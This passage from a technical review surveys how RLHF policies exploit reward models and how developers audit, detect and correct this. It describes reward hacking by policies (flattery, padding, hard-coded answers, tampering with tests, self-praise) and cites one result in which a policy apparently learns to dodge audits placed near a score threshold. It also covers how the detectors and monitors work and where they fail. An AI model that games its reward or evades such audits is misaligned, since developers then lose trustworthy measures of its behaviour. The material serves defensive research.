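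After oversampling the top group, a plain average no longer estimates overall accuracy. The correction weights each group $h$ by its share of all pairs:

$$\hat A=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat A_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of pairs in the group and $\hat A_h$ its accuracy among the labelled ones. If the developer labels 150 pairs from the top 5% and 150 from the rest and finds accuracies of 50% and 72%, the plain average is 61% but the correct estimate is 70.9%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses this estimator for human ratings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains why it remains valid when a model's confidence is badly calibrated. Confidence only sorts the outputs into groups, and the validity comes from random sampling within each group.

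Oversampling makes the overall figure less precise. In this example its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 for 300 random pairs. A developer who wants both figures should take a random sample and add extra pairs from the top.

If audit results also feed into the reward, a policy may learn to avoid the audit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) audited responses during training if one reward model scored them well above another. They set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting model's responses, but as the policy changed, it was catching 8.2%. The number of responses just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than expected, compared with 0.1% when audits were random. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points.

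### A second reward model as a check

A second reward model is a cheaper check than new labels. In the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues, the held-out reward model's scores fell behind the training reward model's after about 150,000 samples. The two scores eventually diverged for policies of all seven sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly with the largest.

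To turn this into an alarm, the developer can compute the share of the training score's gain that the second model doesn't confirm:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in the held-out model's score}}{\text{gain in the training model's score}},$$

after putting both scores on the same scale using the starting model's responses. Wang and colleagues calculated this share with gold reward models in place of the held-out one. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, although the gold score had peaked at step 370. Real progress early in a run keeps the share low long after progress has stopped, so an alarm should use the gain over the last few checkpoints only.

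*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a case where such an alarm would have helped. The researchers trained a policy on medical questions with checklists as the reward. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept climbing to 72%.

Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same way. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves of the data, so if they tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, both models would learn that preference. Sharing a pretrained model also contributes, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained from the same pretrained model overrate the same responses.

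Changing the pretrained model is only a partial solution. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same preference data and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. Neither gave noticeably lower scores to responses that accepted a wrong answer suggested by the user, though the gold reward models scored those responses 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Comparing the two models' scores would have missed this error. The comparison would have been more likely to catch invented details about nonexistent books and companies, because the Qwen model rewarded such details in the starting models' responses, while the Llama model gave them no bonus in the Qwen policy's responses.

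Language models used as judges also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. With this correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs are both wrong on 7.4%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a specialised judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the specialised judge's confident errors. A second reward model is therefore most useful when it is built on a different pretrained model and trained on labels from different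 people, preferably people with time to check facts.

### Automated judges of exploitation

A language model can also read a response and estimate whether it exploits the reward. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark for such judges, covering padding, flattery, hard-coded answers, tampering with tests and several other behaviours. They gave six language models 5,021 prompts with responses from six of the datasets and asked them for a probability of reward hacking.

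The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of clean responses, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2%. The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tools than on the other datasets. The two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so tool use may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

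Even a 2.2% false-alarm rate is high when exploits are rare. If the benchmark has about as many exploits as clean responses, Gemini's 93.4% accuracy implies that it catches about 89% of exploits. Among 10,000 responses with 100 exploits, it would flag 89 exploits and 218 clean responses. Specialised training doesn't reliably help. Fine-tuning a small judge on five of the six datasets usually improved its AUROC on the sixth, but in one case lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729.

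Some exploits leave no clear trace in the text. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for them in the parameter changes that would make a response more likely. For prompt $x$ and response $y$, their fingerprint is

$$F(x,y)=\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,M\,\nabla_\phi\big[-\log p_\phi(y\mid x)\big]\right),$$

where $\phi$ holds a small set of added weights in five layers, $M$ is a fixed random matrix that compresses the gradient to $d$ numbers, and Norm scales the result to length 1. The method sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre and decides which cluster contains the exploits.

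The team tested the method on mathematics and code problems with leaked answers, and on multiple-choice logic questions where a policy can guess the answer. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most exploits and most of what it flags is real. On the logic questions, the fingerprints scored about 80%, compared with 60% for the next-best method and 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. The fingerprints also worked at the earliest mathematics checkpoints. Performance fell once over 90% of responses were exploits, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. Very rare exploits may cause the same problem.

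In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) read the model's internal states while it writes. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders to break the internal states into simpler features, and trained a linear classifier for each monitored layer to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers and flags a response if the average exceeds 50%. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, its F1 scores against GPT-4o's judgements ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

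The classifiers learned to identify which data a model was fine-tuned on, so they may partly detect the style of that data. Neither the gradient nor the activation experiments trained a policy against a reward model of human preferences, so their results may not apply to flattery or padding.

### Warning before exploitation and recognition afterwards

All three detectors recognise exploits that a policy already produces, and Quan and colleagues describe their own task this way. Gradient fingerprints can catch exploitation before it dominates training, but they need enough exploited responses to form a cluster. An activation monitor can flag a response before the model finishes writing it, which may protect a user, but the policy has already learned the exploit.

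To warn of exploitation before it happens, developers have to find errors in the reward model that the policy hasn't yet amplified. Best-of-n sampling is one way to do this. In the earlier example of a flaw in 0.1% of responses, a random sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no flawed ones. If the developer instead draws 64 responses to each of 100 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one for each, about six of the 100 will have the flaw. People who read those six can spot the problem while it is still rare in the policy's ordinary output. This method could still miss an exploit that the policy discovers only after much more training.

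### A monitoring rule for one training run

The following rule combines these methods for a run with 20 checkpoints. It assumes a baseline accuracy of 72.3%, measured on enough pairs from the starting model to treat it as exact. The developer sets all thresholds before training and keeps the results out of the reward.

| Measured at each checkpoint | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 150 random pairs from the current policy, one human label each | Betting stake reaches 40 | Stop the run |
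| 50 pairs of a best-of-64 winner and a random response from the same policy, labelled by people with time to check facts | Separate betting stake reaches 40 | Stop the run |
| Scores from the training reward model and a held-out one on 500 prompts | Over three checkpoints, the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't | Collect 200 human comparisons with the best earlier checkpoint, and stop unless people prefer the current one more than half the time |
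| Share of the same 500 responses that a language-model judge, an outlier test or ensemble disagreement flags | Above the 99th percentile for batches from the starting model | Have people read 50 flagged responses, and stop if they find an exploit whose removal lowers the reward model's score |

The bet on random pairs uses multipliers of 1.24 for an error and 0.91 for a correct choice. The bet on best-of-64 winners tests for a fall in accuracy to 50%, where people like the response the reward model scores highest no more than a random one. If the baseline for these winners is also 72.3%, the multipliers are 1.81 for an error and 0.69 for a correct choice, but the developer should measure that baseline separately. The developer splits each stake into 20 parts and starts betting one part at each checkpoint.

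Each bet has at most a 1 in 40 chance of a false alarm over the whole run, so the chance of a false alarm from either is at most 5%. A fall in random-pair accuracy to 65.7% would take about 640 labels to detect, or four to five checkpoints. A fall to 50% among the winners would take about 60 labels, or one to two checkpoints. The two audits use 4,000 labels in total, about a third of the 12,600 needed for separate audits of random pairs alone. The other two rows don't have a guaranteed false-alarm rate, so they lead to human judgements before anything stops.

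When a bet stops the run, the developer first has two people label some of the pairs to check whether the responses have just become harder to compare. If the reward model has become less accurate, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the losing streak, retrains the reward model, and then continues the run.

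## Correcting the reward model as the policy changes

After an alarm or audit stops a training run, the developer needs a better reward model before continuing. The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers have also tried reweighting the old comparisons and adapting the reward model to unlabelled text from the policy.

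### New labels on current responses

Retraining the reward model on preferences collected from the current policy is nearly as old as RLHF for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues for the idea. It also describes the burden on the developer, who has to keep alternating between labelling, reward learning and policy training while maintaining label quality. Stiennon and colleagues gathered comparisons in rounds in 2020. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Bai and colleagues did so in 2022 to fix poor robustness and calibration. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) lists the Llama 2 and Gemini reports of 2023 as later examples of periodic retraining.

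The timing of the new labels affects how much they reveal. Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's responses contain the self-praising paragraph from earlier sections, which the reward model overrates. If the policy writes both responses in a pair, the undeserved bonus cancels unless exactly one of them contains the paragraph. The share of such pairs is

$$2q(1-q).$$

If half of the policy's responses contain self-praise, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs will compare a response that has it with one that doesn't. If 99% contain it, only about 20 pairs will, and at 99.9%, only about two. A developer who waits until nearly all responses have a flaw can therefore label a thousand pairs and learn almost nothing about it.

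Pairing each current response with one from the starting model can expose a flaw that nearly all current responses share. If 99% of the current responses and 0.1% of the starting model's contain the flaw, about 99% of these mixed pairs will have it in only one response. Mixed pairs provide less information about differences between the current policy's own responses, which policy training compares, so a sensible batch would also include pairs of current responses.

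### Four rounds with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated reward model retraining systematically, though with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a fresh reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

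The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, and some policies drifted more than 200 nats from the starting model. That is over ten times as far as the longest of Stiennon and colleagues' three runs, so the experiment is closer to a stress test than to ordinary practice. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All rounds pooled, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
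| Reward function | Latest reward model, average or lowest score of all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Combining small reward models brought little benefit, but combining larger ones helped more |
| Start of each policy run | Starting model, latest policy, or a mixture of their weights | Restarting from the starting model was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with every method of choosing the training data, as long as the policy restarted from the starting model each time.

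Pooling also had more data, using 4,000 pairs by round four while the other two options used 1,000 each. Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation, so the advantage of pooling may come mostly from quantity. The comparison between round one and the latest-round-only option is more direct because both use 1,000 labels, and the fresh labels still prevented the collapse. The experiment lacks a run with 4,000 labels all collected from the starting model, which would show how much a developer gains by spreading the same labelling budget over several rounds.

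Retraining the reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the latest policy and the data was an equal-sized sample, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A policy that produces only a few kinds of response rarely samples a better one, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce.

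As a compromise, they mixed the weights of the last run's initial policy and its final policy:

$$\theta_{\text{next start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{last start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{last end}}.$$

Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the latest policy, and smaller values undo part of its training. Undoing part of the training improved the average in every round and worked better with the larger reward model, but it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. Returning to the starting model discards the policy's progress along with its faults, which limits how far the policy can improve.

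### Why retraining may never settle

Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Within each round, the gap between the reward model's and the gold model's score distributions eventually grew again as the policy's outputs drifted from the reward model's training text. This is to be expected if each reward model trains on the previous policy's text and then scores a new policy that keeps changing.

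Ideally, the process would reach a performatively stable reward model. A policy optimised against such a model produces text on which retraining gives the same reward model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* cites a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) that guarantees fast convergence to a stable model under three conditions. Two concern the smoothness and curvature of the training loss, and the third is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's text.

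Policy training easily violates the last condition. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 0.01. With $\beta=0.0001$, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring one $e^{0.01/0.0001}=e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. If retraining reverses the difference in scores, the ideal policy favors the other response by the same factor. With a stronger penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the factor is only about 1.2, so the reversal changes the policy much less. Violating the condition removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that retraining will oscillate. The example suggests that limiting drift within each round could make retraining more stable.

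### Reusing the old labels in several stages

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without collecting anything new. Their method trains the policy in stages:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the starting model, then train the policy against it on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. Compute how much more or less probable the current policy makes each old pair, and retrain the reward model on the old pairs with importance weights based on these ratios.
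3. Continue policy training with the new reward model, measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model. Reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The theory requires a new reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much compute. With two retrainings, a run took 653 minutes instead of 549, or 19% longer. Retraining more often than every 100,000 samples gave worse final policies, although it should keep the reward model more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is the value network, which makes large errors just after each reset.

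An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and was used to measure how often the policy's responses beat reference responses. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with three stages of the new method.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
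| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The improvement on summaries is too large and consistent to be chance. It also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, with win rates of 57.0% for standard training and 70.4% for three stages. On the chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. In a longer run on summaries, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

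### Do the importance weights explain the gain?

The method works, but probably not for the reason it was designed to. Let $\rho$ be a pair's density ratio, the weight that the theory calls for. The language-model experiments flattened it to

$$w=\left(\frac{\rho}{0.9+0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The exponent alone would shrink a ratio of $e^{100}$ to a weight of 1.11. The fraction inside the brackets also can't exceed 10, so every weight is at most $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. Weights can move a little further from 1 for pairs that have become less probable. For example, a ratio of $e^{-100}$ gives a weight of 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore learns from almost the same weighted data as the original.

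The strength of the weighting also had no clear effect. Ackermann and colleagues separately tested four exponents with two stages of training and without the limit of 10. Win rates were 74.3% for an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, against 64.4% for standard training. With an exponent of 0.03, a ratio of $e^{100}$ gives a weight of 20, so these runs range from almost no reweighting to a substantial amount. If the weights caused the gain, there should probably be some trend across the exponents, although stronger weights also add noise that could hide it.

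Another set of runs, each with one seed, separated the other changes:

| Training on summaries, Pythia 1B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the KL reference moved to the current policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the three-stage method's 12.1-point gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than two single runs could differ by chance, given the spread between seeds. Moving the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, which may have helped because the original penalty was too strict. Lowering the penalty coefficient alone improved standard training, but not to the level of the full method.

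Retraining could also help without any reweighting, because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model's accidental errors then faces a model with slightly different errors. Running the full method with every weight set to 1 would settle this, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report that experiment. Their only test with unmodified importance weights is a two-dimensional problem with a reward model of four hidden units. There, reweighting made the reward model accurate near the current policy and led to an almost optimal result after three stages, as the theory predicts. Importance weighting can therefore correct a reward model in a simple setting, but there is little evidence that it does so for language models.

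### Synthetic labels from the policy's own responses

Other methods train the reward model on the policy's new text without asking anyone to judge it. Unlabelled text alone can't guarantee that this works, so each method has to assume something about which new responses are better. A wrong assumption can strengthen the errors the method is meant to remove.

Lang and colleagues assume that the answer a policy gives most often is the best one. After an ordinary RLHF run on a 7-billion-parameter model, they sample ten responses per instruction and use another language model to group those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, they use its highest-scoring member as the preferred response and a random response from another group as the rejected one. They add these synthetic pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward model, and train a new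 policy from the starting model.

On 805 instructions, a simulated annotator preferred the new policy to a fixed reference model 50.2% of the time, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO. With human labels and human judges, the figures were 57.4% and 55.1%. If the judgements for the two policies were independent, the 2.3-point difference between the human results would be smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is weak evidence on its own.

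The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model labelled random pairs and 52% when the policy itself did. If the errors were random, about $1/(2\times0.59-1)^2\approx31$ synthetic labels would carry as much information about a slight preference as one correct label.

Systematic errors are worse, because more labels don't average them out. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's false claim in six of ten responses and corrects it in the other four. The method then labels agreement as better, and training the new reward model on those labels reinforces the error. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones, so the labels would reinforce any existing bias toward length.

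Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of this method, and it did worse than standard training in three of four settings. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard training, and its results varied far more between seeds. Differences between their version and the original may account for some of this.

A variant by Lang and colleagues needs no synthetic labels. It takes two responses to the same instruction and trains the reward model's internal representations $z_1$ and $z_2$ to keep what the responses have in common, by adding the loss

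$$-I(z_1;z_2)+D_{\mathrm{SKL}}(z_1,z_2).$$

The first term rewards shared information, and the second, a symmetric KL divergence, penalises differences. The method reached 49.1% with the simulated annotator and 56.5% with human judges. But two responses to the same instruction often differ in quality, and the added loss treats that difference as superficial. A habit that appears in all of the policy's responses, such as self-praise, counts as shared information, so it is likely to survive.

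### Widening score gaps and matching internal states

*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaRM, a method that tries to restore the reward model's ability to distinguish between the policy's new responses. MetaRM alternates between preserving the original preferences and improving this ability. Dou and colleagues report that repeating the process improved the resulting policies.

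Telling two responses apart is useful only if the reward model ranks them correctly. Suppose two new responses score 1.2 and 1.0, but people prefer the one that scores 1.0. If the adaptation widens the gap from 0.2 to 2 without changing the order, the probability the reward model assigns to the wrong ranking rises from 55% to 88%. The original preferences can prevent this only if they contain relevant information about the new responses.

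Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, instead try to make the reward model represent new text the way it represents old text. Their method, DIAL, adds a small network called a critic, which learns to tell from the reward model's internal states whether text is labelled old text or unlabelled new text. The underlying language model learns to make these states indistinguishable, while the scoring layer learns from the old preference labels. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL divergence, this distance stays finite even when the two sources have no text in common.

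With a 2-billion-parameter model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labelled pairs were in English and the test pairs were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labelled pairs came from tidied-up forum posts and the test pairs came from the originals. The test pairs had true labels, so the gains show that the model ranked responses in the new text more accurately, as well as that its internal states for the new and labelled text became more similar.

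Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during policy training. After every PPO epoch, they sampled responses from the current policy and adapted the reward model to them. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of potentially harmful questions that the model should either answer or refuse. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but a choice between answering and refusing is much simpler to judge than an essay, and it offers fewer ways to exploit the reward model.

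Their theory bounds the error on new text by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12 K\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new text and $K$ limits how fast the score can change. Unlike the domain-adaptation bound discussed earlier, it has no term for preferences that old and new text can't share. It can therefore hold only if similar texts also have similar preference orders.

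Wu and Choudhury give an example of how matching can go wrong. Suppose the labelled task is to pick the vegetable from a group of fruits, and the new task is to pick the fruit from a group of vegetables. A reward model could match vegetables with vegetables and fruits with fruits, learn the rule "not a fruit", and be wrong on every new item. They recommend using more varied unlabelled text to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

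Perfect matching would also hide real changes in quality. If the reward model's internal states had the same distribution for old and new responses, its scoring layer would give both sets the same distribution of scores, and the average would stay the same whether the policy had improved or got worse. The reward model might still rank responses to one prompt correctly, which is enough for policy training, but a developer could no longer use its average score to track progress.

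### Alignment collapse

Fresh labels avoid these assumptions, but the policy still determines which responses people label. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can trap repeated retraining in a cycle. The policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, and labels on those responses correct the error, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is wrong. They use the term "alignment collapse" for cases where this cycle keeps the policy away from truly good responses.

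They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower that retrains on whatever the policy writes. An ordinary policy treats the current reward model as fixed. A far-sighted one would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the direction in which labelling this response would move the reward model's parameters, and $\bar g$ is the direction that raises the policy's average score fastest. The added term is the effect of the new label on the policy's future reward. Standard training leaves it out.

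Computing this term exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only how labelling a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model minimises squared error against true quality $U$, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose the squared gradient is 1 and the correction has a coefficient of 0.5. A response that scores 5 but is worth 2 drops to 3.5, and one that scores 3 but is worth 5 rises to 4, which puts the two in the right order. With a coefficient of 1, each corrected score equals true quality exactly. The correction is powerful because it contains the answer the reward model was supposed to predict.

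The simplification also removes a strange incentive. The exact term favours any label that would raise the policy's future scores, even if correcting one response's score inflates the scores of others. The simplified term depends only on the score of the labelled response, which an accurate label moves closer to its true value.

The derivation assumes a compact set of possible texts, smooth models, and a reward model that comes close to its best fit between policy updates. It also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Neural networks don't meet this last condition. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points while training a small network, and at every one the loss curved downwards in some direction. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula, with an average cosine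 similarity of 0.96. Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training omits a term, and they describe a poor equilibrium for a linear reward model, but they don't show that large reward models must collapse.

Collapse occurred in a simulation where the policy chose ten numbers and true quality peaked at one point. The reward model was a small network that learned from the latest 50 samples, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new ones. The policy without the correction approached the peak and then drifted away, while the policy with the correction reached it.

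### The Llama-3.2-1B test

In practice, nobody knows $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a lookahead penalty that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. In its simplest form, the estimate is the change in a response's score:

$$r_{t}(x,y)-r_{t-1}(x,y).$$

If updating the reward model on new labels lowers a response's score from 5.0 to 4.6, the old score was probably too high, and the penalty lowers the score further. For preference pairs, the penalty is based on the change in the gap between the two scores. The penalty can't detect an error that the new labels didn't affect, because the score stays the same.

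The experiment tested the penalties on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy over 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight short responses and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the original Llama model then compared that response with a reference response, and the reward model learned from its preference. To evaluate the trained policies, another language model compared their answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

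The policy trained with the oracle's preferences in the penalty beat ordinary retraining 440 to 256 with 121 ties, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The lookahead version beat ordinary retraining 242 to 201 with 374 ties, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties, or 52.5% counting each tie as half a win. All three policies scored about the same on two general knowledge and reasoning tests.

The larger gain isn't a fair estimate of what the penalty can achieve in practice, because the oracle scored all eight candidates instead of only the chosen one. The oracle also measured quality by the probability the original Llama model assigned to a response. Since the policy started as that model, the penalty favoured text close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty does, which may explain part of the improvement.

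The lookahead result is more relevant but less certain. Each method had only one training run, so the reported one-sided p-value of 0.029 accounts for chance differences between questions but not between runs. None of the comparisons includes the policy before training, so the test doesn't establish that ordinary retraining had made the policy worse. However, the estimated errors had the same sign as the oracle's in about 93% of cases, and the penalty changed which response the policy learned from in 45% of rounds.

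### When retraining helps and when it collapses

These results seem to conflict with the steady improvement over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but the conditions were very different. In that paper's successful runs, each reward model started fresh with at least 1,000 labels, and the policy was reset to the starting model each round. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, the policy was never reset, and the small reward model kept only its last 50 samples.

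Changing those conditions largely removed the collapse. With 256 units per layer instead of 32, ordinary retraining came close to the best response. Keeping every past sample had a similar effect, but enlarging the memory from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help. Similarly, the best configuration in the four-round study pooled all the data and restarted the policy, while the worst used an equal-sized sample and continued from the latest policy. Developers who retrain repeatedly should therefore keep the old comparisons, use a reward model large enough to fit them, and be prepared to discard a damaged policy.

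None of this corrects mistakes in the labels. If annotators overrate self-praise, more rounds of labeling only teach the reward model that preference more precisely, and the policy keeps getting extra reward for praising itself.
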